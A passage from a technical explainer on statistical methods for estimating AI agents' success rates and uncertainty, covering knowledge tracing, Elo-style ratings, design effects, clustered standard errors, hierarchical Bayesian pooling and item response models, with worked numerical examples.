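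*Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler layout, closer to our yes/no table of tasks and skills. It covers entries to a contest in which groups of agents have to cooperate in 51 scenarios. Each ability starts at Beta(1, 1). If a scenario demands an ability, that ability's factor in the product is the entry's probability of having it. If not, the factor is a "base chance", which is the same for every absent demand and starts at Beta(5, 1). Three of the 16 original demands occurred in exactly the same scenarios, so no method could separate them. Tešić and colleagues dropped such duplicates, along with demands that weren't associated with lower scores, and kept seven.

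The best-scoring entries had high base chances, and some weaker entries were better at following conventions or returning favours. This suggests that the leaders did well mainly where the contest didn't require cooperation, which fits the organisers' report that the winner used rules written by hand for particular environments. However, the layout predicted scores poorly for several entries, and Tešić and colleagues present profiles only for entries where it explained more than a quarter of the variation.

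### Knowledge tracing

Knowledge tracing assumes that a student either has a skill or lacks it, and tracks the probability that she has it. *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor* (Corbett and Anderson, 1992) applied the method to a program that teaches programming, and *Knowledge tracing* (Corbett and Anderson, 1994) became the standard reference. Tutoring systems still use the method widely.

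The method has four settings for each skill: the probability that the student has it at the start, the chance of guessing correctly without it, the chance of slipping up despite having it, and the chance of learning it at each opportunity. Let the starting probability be 0.50, the guess rate 0.2 and the slip rate 0.1. After a success, the probability that the student has the skill is

(0.5 × 0.9)/(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.82.

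After a failure it is

(0.5 × 0.1)/(0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.11.

These steps are much larger than those of the Beta update, because there are only two possibilities to choose between. With the same settings and no learning, our agent's results give:

| Task family | Solved | Beta mean | Probability of having the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code repair | 9 of 10 | 0.83 | above 0.999 |
| Data analysis | 6 of 10 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
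| Web research | 4 of 10 | 0.42 | 0.002 |
| Form filling | 3 of 3 | 0.80 | 0.99 |

The difference between six and four successes could easily be luck, yet it moves the probability that the agent has the skill from 0.67 to 0.002. An agent that succeeds half the time fits neither state, since the model's success rate is 90% for an agent with the skill and 20% for one without it. Bijl objects that a 60% chance of mastery could mean either that we know little about the student or that we have watched her succeed 60% of the time. Knowledge tracing suits skills that are close to all-or-nothing, such as logging in to a particular system, but the Beta distribution is safer for most task families.

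The method's last step allows for learning. If the student doesn't have the skill, she acquires it at each opportunity with probability T, so the estimate P becomes

P + (1 − P)T.

This makes sense for a student, who learns from doing an exercise. But a language model's weights don't change during a test, and if each task begins with an empty memory, the agent can't carry anything over. The evaluator should then set T to zero. With T = 0.1, the estimate for an agent that failed every task would never fall below about 0.11 at the start of the next one, because the learning step would raise it again after each failure. With T = 0, three failures bring the estimate down to 0.002.

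### When the model, its memory or its harness changes

An agent's skill can change between tests when a developer replaces the model, the agent keeps notes from earlier tasks, or someone gives it a better browser. The old results then describe a different system. The safest response is to start a new count of successes and failures for each combination of model, memory and harness, which is one reason to record all three for every attempt.

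Starting again from a flat prior, however, discards a lot of evidence that is still relevant, since a new version is usually similar to the last one. The evaluator can keep part of that evidence by multiplying the old success and failure counts by a fraction. If she keeps half of the agent's nine successes and one failure on code repair, Beta(10, 2) becomes Beta(5.5, 1.5). The mean falls from 0.83 to 0.79, and the standard deviation rises from 10 to 15 percentage points, so new results will move the estimate more. To choose the fraction, she can run the new version on a random sample of the old tasks and see how many results change.

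Bijl's method also discounts old evidence, but according to time without practice. It moves the mean towards one half, normally halving the distance each year. A fixed model's skill doesn't decline between tests, so this rule would be wrong for it. But tasks can go out of date. A website that the agent handled in March may have a new layout by October, so for web research some discounting over time is reasonable even if the agent hasn't changed.

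Memory that persists between tasks is harder to deal with, because the agent that attempts task 20 may be better than the one that attempted task 1. The evaluator can wipe the memory before each task if she wants to know what the agent can do when it is new. To measure how it does after a month of use, she has to keep the memory and track how the results change. Tešić and colleagues checked for such a trend before combining results from up to 80 episodes. They fitted a line to the scores against the episode number, and its slope was practically zero. With only ten tasks, the same check would miss all but the largest trends.

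### Elo-style ratings

The Beta update gives a success on a trivial task as much weight as a success on a very hard one. Basic knowledge tracing has the same weakness, which *Supercharging BKT with Multidimensional Generalizable IRT and Skill Discovery* addresses by combining knowledge tracing with item response models. Arpad Elo's chess rating system offers a simpler fix. It raises a player's rating after a win, and raises it more if the opponent was strong. An evaluator can treat each task as an opponent whose rating is the task's difficulty.

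If the agent has ability θ and the task has difficulty d, its expected chance of success is σ(θ − d). Afterwards she replaces θ with

θ + K(y − σ(θ − d)),

where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and K sets the size of the steps. Let θ be 0 and K be 0.4. A task with difficulty −2 is one the agent should solve 88% of the time, so solving it adds only 0.05 to its rating, while failing it subtracts 0.35. For a task with difficulty 2 it is the other way round: a success adds 0.35 and a failure subtracts 0.05.

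An evaluator testing only one system has to get the task difficulties from another source, such as other systems' results or ratings of the tasks' demands. In chess, both players' ratings change after each game, but updating both ability and difficulty this way doesn't work with one system, because its results depend only on the gap between the two. The evaluator could raise every ability and difficulty by one without changing any prediction.

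An Elo-style rating also has no uncertainty interval. With a constant K, it never settles, because each new result can move it as much as the first one did. If the agent attempts only tasks on which it has even odds, K = 0.4 leaves the rating fluctuating by about 0.46 in either direction, or 11 percentage points of success, however many tasks it attempts. A constant K is useful for tracking an agent that changes, but it wastes information about a fixed model, for which K should shrink as results accumulate. Tešić and colleagues note that many such rating methods are also sensitive to results in which the stronger player doesn't consistently win. An agent that solves hard coding tasks but fails easy searches produces such results, so the evaluator should keep a separate rating for each task family.

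### Repeated attempts and selected tasks

All these updates assume that each result is new evidence about the family. Suppose the evaluator runs each of the ten web-research tasks ten times, and the agent succeeds in 40 of the 100 attempts. With one attempt at each task, the 95% interval was 0.17 to 0.69. Counting all 100 attempts gives Beta(41, 61) and narrows the interval to 0.31 to 0.50, even though the evaluator has still sampled only ten tasks.

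In the notation of the previous section, R attempts at each of M tasks are worth about

MR/(1 + (R − 1)ρ)

attempts at separate tasks. For ρ between 0.59 and 0.95, her 100 attempts are worth between 16 and 10. She can correct for this by dividing both counts by the same factor before adding them. With ρ = 0.59 she would get Beta(7.3, 10.5), and an interval from roughly 0.20 to 0.64. Knowledge tracing deals with the problem more bluntly: according to the teaching slides *KT Learning Lab 1*, only the first attempt at each item counts.

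The contest study has a version of this problem. Tešić and colleagues turned 80 episodes of each scenario into 16 averages, which gave 816 rows for most entries. They used 80% of the rows to fit the layout and the rest to test it. They split the data by row rather than by scenario, so the test gives little evidence of how well a profile would predict an entry's performance on a scenario it had never faced.

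Choosing which tasks to rerun based on earlier results causes a different error. If an agent's overall success rate is p, its chance of success on a second attempt at a task it has just failed is p(1 − ρ). With p = 0.4 and ρ = 0.59 this is 16%, so if the evaluator reruns only the six failed web-research tasks, she should expect about one more success. The agent's score would rise from 40% to 50% without any improvement in the agent, because she reran its failures but not its successes.

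The evaluator can also bias the result downwards. Suppose several of the agent's failures in data analysis involved joining two tables. To diagnose the problem, she writes ten more tasks about joining tables, and the agent solves two. Adding these to the original 6 of 10 would give 8 of 20, which reflects her choice of tasks as much as the agent's skill. She should base her estimate for the family on the original ten tasks and report table joins separately. Adaptive tests also choose each task based on earlier answers, but they avoid this bias by including every task's difficulty in the model.

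### Bayesian-Agent

Wu and colleagues built a system that uses these updates to manage an agent while it works. In *Bayesian-Agent* a "skill" is a written procedure that the harness gives to the model, such as instructions for producing an output file. The system keeps a Beta distribution for the success rate of each procedure, starting from Beta(1, 1). It also counts how often features such as the context, the kind of failure and the number of tokens used have gone with success or failure, and combines these frequencies into an estimate for similar situations. It then takes the first action in this list whose condition holds:

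| Action | Condition |
|---|---|
| Retire the procedure | At least three failures, and an estimated success rate below 0.45 |
| Patch it | The same kind of failure at least twice |
| Split it into several | At least three contexts and four attempts |
| Compress it | At least three attempts, and an estimated success rate of 0.72 or more |
| Explore further | Anything else |

The thresholds are fixed defaults, and some can be met with very little evidence. For example, a procedure that works 60% of the time has a 32% chance of meeting the retirement condition within its first five attempts.

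Wu and colleagues tested whether the prior helps by running the system on 40 financial tasks from RealFin-Bench and comparing it with a version that uses the raw success rate. They also report how each harness did without updating procedures. The table gives the number of tasks solved with two DeepSeek models.

| Harness and model | No updating | Raw success rate | Bayesian estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
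| Native, V4 Flash | 25 | 15 | 28 |
| Native, V4 Pro | 26 | 18 | 28 |
| GenericAgent, V4 Flash | 18 | 21 | 21 |
| GenericAgent, V4 Pro | 24 | 23 | 26 |

On the native harness, the Bayesian version completed 10 to 13 more tasks than the raw-rate version, but the raw-rate version did worse than no updating, often because it stopped before writing the required file. Compared with no updating, the Bayesian version completed two or three more tasks out of 40, which could be luck in any one row. On a third harness, MiniSWEAgent, the Bayesian version made no difference with one model and completed two fewer tasks with the other. The native Bayesian runs used more than twice as many tokens as the raw-rate runs.

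The paper's larger gains come from a second mode, which reruns only the failed tasks from a finished run, using revised procedures. With GenericAgent and V4 Flash, this raised the score from 16 to 19 of 20 on SOP-Bench, from 18 to 20 of 20 on Lifelong AgentBench and from 18 to 26 of 40 on RealFin-Bench. Wu and colleagues compare these scores with the original run, not with a plain retry, so some of the gain may come from retrying alone. On RealFin-Bench, the system repaired 8 of 22 failed tasks. If ρ were between 0.59 and 0.95, as on the code benchmark mentioned earlier, a plain retry would repair about four at most. The revised procedures therefore probably helped, though nobody has measured ρ for these tasks.

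Wu and colleagues also ran the tasks in a different order, and the number solved on RealFin-Bench went from 28 to 27. The Beta counts don't depend on order, but early failures change the procedures the agent uses later, which changes the later results. Their error analysis assumes a fixed version of each procedure, but every patch creates a new version and makes some of the earlier evidence stale. The published algorithm doesn't reset or discount the old counts after a patch, so the system may retire a procedure because of failures that the patch has already fixed.

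## Error bars and pooling across task families

An evaluator learns less from repeated attempts at one task than from attempts at separate tasks. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of tasks from one family compared with tasks from different families. An agent that can't read tables on web pages will fail many web-research tasks for that reason, so the evaluator learns less from the fifth such failure than from the first. The error bar on an overall score has to be wider to account for this.

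### The design effect

Suppose a system attempts ten tasks in each of ten families and solves 60 of the 100. The numbers solved in each family are 10, 9, 9, 8, 7, 6, 4, 4, 2 and 1. If every task had the same 60% chance of success, these counts would typically differ from six by about 1.5. They actually differ by about 3, so some families are clearly easier for this system than others.

The textbook formula ignores the families and gives a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or 4.9 percentage points. To correct it, the evaluator can reuse the formula for repeated attempts, with families in place of tasks. Let ρ now stand for the share of the variation between single results that comes from differences between families, which is about 0.3 here. With m tasks in each family, the variance grows by a factor that survey statisticians call the design effect:

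1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7.

The standard error grows by a factor of √3.7, to 9.4 points, and the 95% interval widens from 50–70% to 42–78%. The 100 tasks give about as much information as 100/3.7 = 27 independent ones. If the evaluator can run another 100 tasks, adding ten to each existing family lowers the standard error to 9.0 points, while drawing ten new families lowers it to 6.7.

This correction assumes that the ten families are a sample from a wider range of work. If a firm's work consists of exactly these ten families in equal parts, differences between them aren't a source of error, and the standard error is √(0.24 × 0.7/100), or 4.1 points. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) compares the two cases on MATH-500, whose problems fall into 35 combinations of subject and level. Scores varied 2.87 times as much when the combinations in the test changed from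 one draw to the next as when the mix stayed fixed. With a fixed mix, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score 99% of the time. So a buyer who chose our agent's four families because they make up the firm's work needs no design effect for families, but may need one for web-research tasks that share a website.

Repeated attempts at each task add another level of grouping, runs within tasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) first averages each task's runs, then includes the error of those averages in the error of the overall mean.

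### Clustered standard errors

An evaluator rarely knows ρ in advance, but she can calculate the error directly from the results. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences, for language model tests whose questions come in groups. Apart from a negligible correction, his formula is

SE = (1/n) × √(Σ_c (Σ_i (s_ic − s̄))²),

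where s_ic is the result on task i in family c, s̄ is the overall score and n is the number of tasks. In each family, the evaluator compares the number solved with the number she would expect from the overall score. In our example the differences are 4, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0, −2, −2, −4 and −5. Their squares add up to 88, and √88/100 gives 9.4 points again.

Miller reports both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks:

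| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Textbook error | Clustered error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM (maths in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 0.86 | 1.62 |

DROP's 9,622 questions give only about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. MGSM, with ten versions of each problem, has a design effect of about 3.5, close to the one in our example.

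Miller also warns against lowering the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, to shrink error bars. Suppose a model's chances of success on a set of true/false questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At the normal temperature, two-thirds of the variance in single answers is luck, which repeated attempts can average out. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it gets each question either right every time or wrong every time. The variance in single answers is the same, but repeated attempts can no longer reduce it.

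Clustered standard errors are too small when there are few groups. The cluster bootstrap, which redraws whole groups at random thousands of times and measures how much the score varies, has the same problem. METR uses a similar method for its time horizon. Qiu tested the bootstrap on GSM-Symbolic, which turns school maths problems into templates with many variants, and on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 code repositories. For tests with ten variants of each of ten templates, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time. With 20 tasks from each of two repositories, they contained it 53% of the time. With 40 tasks from one repository, they never contained it, because every redraw has the same 40 tasks and the interval therefore has zero width.

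Qiu's solution is to take ρ from earlier results. On SWE-bench, the public results of ten other systems predicted a typical new system's extra spread to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two repositories. Widening the ordinary intervals by the square root of the design effect brought their coverage to between 93% and 98% on both benchmarks. Coverage fell as low as 76% when a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded.

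ρ also varies widely between benchmarks. On GSM-Symbolic it was about 0.74, so the standard deviation of the score rose from 2.7 points with 100 templates to 9.2 with ten. On SWE-bench it was typically about 0.03, and 40 tasks from two repositories still gave about as much information as 26 random ones. An evaluator who borrows ρ should therefore take it from the same benchmark or one built in the same way.

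### Comparing two systems on the same tasks

When two systems attempt the same tasks, Miller recommends analysing the difference in their results task by task. Suppose systems A and B both attempt 100 tasks:

| | B solved | B failed |
|---|---|---|
| A solved | 55 | 5 |
| A failed | 15 | 25 |

On the same 100 tasks, A scores 60% and B scores 70%. The evaluator can estimate the uncertainty in B's lead from the difference between their scores on each task. This difference is 1 on the 15 tasks that only B solved, −1 on the five that only A solved, and 0 on the 80 where the systems agree, which give no evidence about which is better. Its variance is 0.20 − 0.10² = 0.19, so the standard error of B's lead is √(0.19/100), or 4.4 points. The 95% interval runs from about 1 to 19 points, so the lead doesn't look like luck. If the evaluator instead treated the two scores as independent, the standard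 error would be √(0.24/100 + 0.21/100), or 6.7 points, and the interval would run from −3 to 23 points, which includes zero.

Pairing works because many of the same tasks are hard for both systems. Miller calls the gain "free" because it needs no extra attempts. But pairing requires each system's result on every task, so it isn't possible when a developer publishes only total scores.

Task families also affect the error bar on the difference between A and B. Suppose the 100 tasks come from ten families, and B solves six more than A in one family, four more in another, and the same number in the other eight. Applying the clustered formula to the differences gives a standard error of 6.5 points, which puts the interval back at −3 to 23. B is better on these 100 tasks, but its lead comes from two families, and ten new families might include none like them.

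### Error bars for small tests

Miller's formulas rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that many tests, such as the 15-problem AIME contest, are too small for this approximation. For our agent's nine code repairs out of ten, the textbook interval runs from 71% to an impossible 109%.

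Intervals that look reasonable can also be too narrow. In the simulations described earlier, the textbook 95% interval contained the true success rate only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 tasks. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated tasks in groups, clustered standard errors were also inaccurate on small tests. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups was accurate at every test size.

The simulations favour the Bayesian methods because they draw the true success rates from the distribution those methods use as a prior. But when Bowyer and colleagues tried mismatched priors, Bayesian coverage was still generally at least as good as that of the textbook intervals. Even *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which chooses a non-Bayesian framework for its software, concedes that one of the intervals it recommends is evidence in favour of Bayesian methods.

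For one family of independent tasks, the Wilson interval and the flat-prior Beta interval are nearly the same. For code repair, the Wilson interval starts at 0.60 and the Beta interval at 0.59. To compare two families, or two systems tested on different tasks, the evaluator can draw a few thousand values from each posterior and subtract one set from the other. For our agent, this gives an 80% probability that it is better at data analysis than at web research. With thousands of independent questions, all these methods give nearly the same answer, and Miller's formulas are fine.

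### Partial pooling

A hierarchical Bayesian model gives each task family its own success rate and draws those rates from a shared distribution. This produces a more accurate error bar for the overall score and improves the estimates for families with few tasks.

With a flat prior, our agent's three successes in form filling gave an estimate of 0.80. If the evaluator instead assumes the agent has the same success rate in every family, the estimate is its overall score, 0.67. Partial pooling is a compromise that uses results from the other families to set the prior. The agent solved 19 of 30 tasks in those families, so a reasonable choice is Beta(6, 4), which has a mean of 0.60 and the weight of ten earlier attempts. After the three successes, it becomes Beta(9, 4), with a mean of 9/13, or 0.69. The 95% interval is 0.43 to 0.90, compared with 0.40 to 0.99 under the flat prior.

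With the same prior, the estimate for code repair falls from the raw 0.90 to 0.75, and the estimate for web research rises from 0.40 to 0.50. This pull towards the shared average, known as shrinkage, makes sense because the best and worst scores in a set are usually partly due to luck. Shrinkage is strongest for families with few tasks.

The weight of ten attempts was a guess, but a hierarchical model can learn it from the data. Write the prior as Beta(κμ, κ(1 − μ)), where μ is the average success rate across families and κ is the prior's weight in attempts. The earlier formula for the mean after S successes in n attempts then becomes

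(S + κμ)/(n + κ).

κ should be large if the families' scores differ by no more than chance would produce, and small if they differ by much more. The correlation ρ in the design effect is exactly 1/(κ + 1), so a κ of 10 corresponds to a correlation of 0.09, and the correlation of 0.3 in our earlier example corresponds to a κ of only 2.3. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) uses the same relation for the spread between tasks, with prior distributions on both the average and the spread.

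To show how the evaluator learns about κ, we fix μ at 0.6 and assume κ is equally likely to be 2, 5, 10 or 40 at the start. The evaluator calculates the probability of the observed family scores under each value of κ, then applies Bayes' rule. The last two columns give the resulting probabilities for our agent and for the system with ten families.

| Weight κ | Correlation ρ | Form-filling estimate | Probability, agent's four families | Probability, ten families |
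|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 21% | 58% |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.75 | 30% | 35% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.69 | 29% | 7% |
| 40 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 21% | 0.2% |

Ten families are enough to rule out strong pooling. Our agent's four families provide almost no information about κ, so its estimate depends largely on the choice of prior. Averaging over the four rows gives a form-filling estimate of 0.73. A full model averages over a continuous range of values for both κ and μ.

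A quicker method, empirical Bayes, fits the prior to the data and then treats it as known. *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors* uses this method to pool success rates across a benchmark's tasks when there are few attempts at each. Empirical Bayes would be a poor choice with only four families, because it uses only one row of a table like this.

### When a family really is different

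Pooling lowers the average error across families, but it can make the estimate for an unusual family worse. Suppose the agent's true success rate at filling in forms is 98%. With the Beta(6, 4) prior, the estimate is 0.69 after 3 successes out of 3, 0.87 after 20 out of 20, and only 0.93 after 50 out of 50.

In a safety test, this error could be serious. Suppose a system solves about 10% of the tasks in most hacking task families, but all three in one family. A Beta(1, 9) prior gives an estimate of 4/13, or 0.31, for that family, whereas a flat prior gives 0.80. The three successes may well be luck, but the evaluator shouldn't conclude that just from the system's weakness in other families. It would be better to run more tasks in that family and report the unpooled estimate next to the pooled one.

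An evaluator can check whether pooling improves predictions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial that compared novices who had a language model with novices who had only the internet. It fitted statistical models with and without pooling across the trial's five tasks, and chose the pooled version by leave-one-out cross-validation, which measures how well a model predicts each result from all the others.

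A prior on the spread that is too narrow can also make pooling too strong. *OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark of programming in a game engine, pools the difficulties of its tasks. In 54.7% of the 1,092 combinations of model and task, the model passed every attempt or failed every attempt, so difficulties must vary widely. *OpenGameEval* reports that its prior shrank the spread of difficulties more than the data warranted.

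With a larger data set, the evaluator can model the exceptions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) pools 29,923 results from 54 AI models on nine benchmarks. Its statistical model includes an average effect for each AI model and an effect for each pair of AI model and benchmark, so an AI model can be unusually good at one benchmark without raising its estimates on all the others by the same amount.

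### HiBayES

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, present the UK AI Security Institute's framework for fitting such models. UK AISI's *HiBayES* software works with logs from Inspect, the institute's testing framework. In the simplest version, the number of successes in family j out of n_j tasks depends on a success rate p_j, and

log(p_j/(1 − p_j)) ~ Normal(μ, τ).

The left side is the log-odds of success, the inverse of the logistic function. The families' log-odds follow a bell curve with mean μ and spread τ, so a smaller τ means more pooling, which brings the families' estimates closer together. The software estimates μ, τ and every p_j at once by drawing thousands of samples from the posterior.

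Luettgau and colleagues applied this to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. They estimated 0.47 for coding (95% interval 0.44 to 0.49) and 0.84 for reasoning (0.83 to 0.85). An average over all the questions would be about 0.78, because most of them test reasoning. Their overall estimate instead lies halfway between the two domains, with a wide interval. This removes the effect of having more reasoning questions, but the midpoint is the right summary only for someone who cares equally about both domains.

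Pooling hardly changes the estimates with this many questions, but the prior would matter far more on a small test. In the example, τ has a prior shaped like the right half of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, which makes values above 0.2 unlikely. For success rates near 60%, the shared average has the weight of about 400 earlier attempts if τ is 0.1, and about 100 if τ is 0.2. The estimates for our agent's four families, including code repair, would then all be within a few points of 65%. Luettgau and colleagues advise simulating results from the priors before fitting a model, which would reveal this problem. An evaluator with 33 tasks should choose a much wider prior for τ.

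They also propose treating two systems' performance as equivalent if one system's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule is unsafe for small tests. Our agent's flat-prior interval for code repair, 0.59 to 0.98, lies inside its interval for form filling, 0.40 to 0.99, but only because the form-filling interval is based on three forms and is therefore wide. To claim that two success rates are equal, the evaluator should show that the interval for their difference is narrow and close to zero.

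For agents, Luettgau and colleagues used GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks, and had each model attempt each task ten times. Most tasks had a success rate of either 0 or 1. A statistical model that assigns the same success rate to every task at a given difficulty level can't reproduce this pattern, so they let each task have its own rate, drawn from a Beta distribution. They compare the two statistical models and argue that the second predicts such data better. The same kind of model can include differences between prompts as another level.

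Others have since used the framework. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) used it to check whether ending an evaluation early would have changed the conclusions. The paper paired each task's results from the full and shortened runs, then pooled the differences.

A follow-up, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compares hierarchical models with textbook intervals, a bootstrap over tasks and a cluster bootstrap. The hierarchical models were less biased on question-and-answer benchmarks. On an agent benchmark, their estimates of the benefit from extra reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from the cluster bootstrap. Stability is weaker evidence for a method than accuracy, because a strong prior keeps estimates stable even when they are wrong.

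## Estimating latent ability with item response models

Partial pooling improves an estimate by using the agent's results in other task families. An item response model uses the results of other systems as well. If the agent solved a task that nine out of ten other systems failed, that success is stronger evidence of its ability than solving a task that every system solved. The model gives each system an ability, θ, and each task up to four properties, and predicts the chance of success from them.

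### From one parameter to four

With b for a task's difficulty, Rasch's one-parameter model is

P = σ(θ − b).

The two-parameter model adds a slope (discrimination), a, to each task:

P = σ(a(θ − b)).

A high slope means that systems with ability slightly below the task's difficulty usually fail and those with ability slightly above it usually succeed. A vaguely worded question that strong and weak systems answer equally well has a slope near zero.

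The three-parameter model adds a floor, c, for successes that need no ability. On a question with four options, random guessing gives c = 0.25. The four-parameter model adds a ceiling, d, for tasks that even the strongest system sometimes fails, for example because a website doesn't always load:

P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b)).

The table shows the chance of success on a task of difficulty 0 as each parameter is added.

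| Model | θ = −2 | θ = 0 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One parameter | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Two, with slope 2 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Three, with floor 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Four, with ceiling 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.89 |

Faulty scorers also create floors and ceilings. The scorer in our earlier example accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, so every task has a floor of 0.05 and a ceiling of 0.90.

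### Working out an ability by hand

Suppose that other systems' results have already established the difficulties of three tasks as −1, 0 and 1, all with slope 1. The agent solves the first two and fails the third. If its ability is θ, the probability of this result is

σ(θ + 1) × σ(θ) × (1 − σ(θ − 1)).

This is 0.12 for θ = −1, 0.27 for θ = 0, 0.33 for θ = 0.8 and 0.23 for θ = 2. Maximum likelihood chooses the ability that makes the result most probable. With equal slopes, this is the ability at which the expected number of successes equals the actual number:

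σ(θ + 1) + σ(θ) + σ(θ − 1) = 2.

At θ = 0.80 the three terms are 0.86, 0.69 and 0.45, which add up to 2.00, so the estimate is about 0.80.

Three tasks are very little evidence, so the 95% interval is wide, from about −1.8 to 3.4. If the agent had solved all three, there would be no finite estimate, because a higher ability would always fit better. A prior keeps the estimate finite. With a standard normal prior (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), the most probable ability θ is the one at which the actual number of successes exceeds the expected number by θ. At θ = 0.30 the expected number is 1.69, which is 0.31 short of 2, so the estimate falls to about 0.30. The interval narrows to between −1.2 and 1.8, and three successes out of three would give an estimate of 0.93.

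With equal slopes, the ability estimate depends only on the number of successes. The agent would also get 0.80 if it had failed the easiest task and solved the other two. With unequal slopes, each success counts in proportion to its task's slope. Suppose the three tasks have slopes of 0.5, 1 and 2. A system that solves only the first two gets a maximum-likelihood ability of 0.50, and one that solves only the last two gets 1.91.

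*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that two language models both scored 83.3% on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, but had estimated abilities of 1.2 and 0.6. The model with the higher estimate did better on the harder questions, which also had steeper slopes.

Jo and Wilson object that ability in this sense is a parameter of the chosen formula, and that people who read it as accuracy will misinterpret it. Switching from a one-parameter model to a two-parameter model can change a ranking on the same data. In defence of the method, Li and colleagues split each of five benchmarks into random halves and ranked the models on each half. On WinoGrande, the two rankings correlated at 0.94 when based on accuracy and 0.98 when based on ability. Using ability also brought rankings on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, closer to rankings on a separate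 test of elementary mathematics (0.74, compared with 0.50 for accuracy).

So the slopes seem to capture something real about these models. But a firm may still need a low-slope task done every day, and then it should look at the plain success rate.

### Fitting abilities and tasks together

Usually the evaluator doesn't know the difficulties and slopes, and has to estimate them from the response matrix along with the abilities. One way is to alternate between the two:

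1. Start with rough abilities, such as each system's share of tasks solved.
2. Hold the abilities fixed and find the difficulty and slope that best fit each task's results.
3. Hold the tasks fixed and find the best ability for each system, as in the example above.
4. Rescale, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) uses this approach and warns that it may settle on a solution that isn't the best overall. Another common approach, marginal maximum likelihood, treats the abilities as draws from a bell curve and averages over them while estimating the task parameters. It then estimates each system's ability.

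The rescaling is necessary because the data don't determine the scale. As with Elo-style ratings, shifting every ability and difficulty by the same amount changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Evaluators usually set the average ability of the systems in the fit to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. An ability of 1.2 then means 1.2 standard deviations above the average of those systems, and adding ten stronger systems to the fit would lower it.

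Ability estimates from separate fits are comparable only if the fits share some systems or tasks. Li and colleagues had too many questions to fit at once, so they fitted them in blocks of at least 100. Every AI model had answered every question, so they could shift and rescale each block's ability estimates to have the same average and spread.

### Too few systems, or too many alike

Tests of people typically have far more test-takers than questions, often thousands, while AI evaluations have far more tasks than models. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted 5,067 tasks from eight safety benchmarks using the results of at most 192 language models. With so few models, on some tasks every model above a certain ability happens to pass and every model below it fails, which makes the best-fitting slope for those tasks infinite.

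Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested how much the slopes depended on chance by randomly dividing the models into two halves and fitting each half separately. They then compared the slopes of the 25 tasks that were steepest in the first half with the slopes of the same tasks in the second. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the slopes in the second half were only 28% as large as in the first. Adding priors that discourage extreme values raised this to 68%.

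In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, the error in a task's estimated difficulty and slope shrinks with the square root of the number of systems, so halving the error takes four times as many systems. Repeated runs of the same system don't count as additional systems. The error in a system's estimated ability shrinks in the same way with the number of tasks.

Near-identical systems add little information, for the same reason that repeated attempts add little. If 40 of the 50 systems in a matrix are variants of one base model, the fitted difficulties mostly describe how hard the items are for that base model. When Takayama and Shimizu plotted ability against average score for thousands of models on one subject, the points formed separate bands, and one band was mostly models derived from Mistral's.

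Land and Bikel, in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, chose their 114 models so that the correlation between any two models' patterns of right and wrong answers was below 0.8. They still think the number of effectively independent models is lower than 114.

With only one agent to test, our evaluator has to estimate task difficulties from other systems' results on each task. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) presents a shared repository of such results. As a demonstration, it fits a one-ability item response model to three datasets and finds that the puzzles in one of them, Wordle Arena, are generally harder and vary more in difficulty than the science questions in GPQA Diamond. This suggests that GPQA Diamond will stop distinguishing between strong systems sooner than Wordle Arena will.

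### Which version fits

Extra parameters never make the best possible fit worse, so evaluators need to check whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared all four versions on each of their eight benchmarks. A statistical test rejected equal slopes on every benchmark, and the fitted slopes within each one differed by a factor of about ten.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also compared the models using AIC and BIC, two criteria that reward a good fit and penalise each added parameter. The two-parameter model had the better AIC on every benchmark. BIC's penalty is about two and a half times as large as AIC's with this many AI models, and the one-parameter model had the better BIC on seven of the eight benchmarks. They chose two parameters anyway because the slopes vary so widely. That seems reasonable, though the disagreement between the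 criteria shows how little evidence there is for each individual slope.

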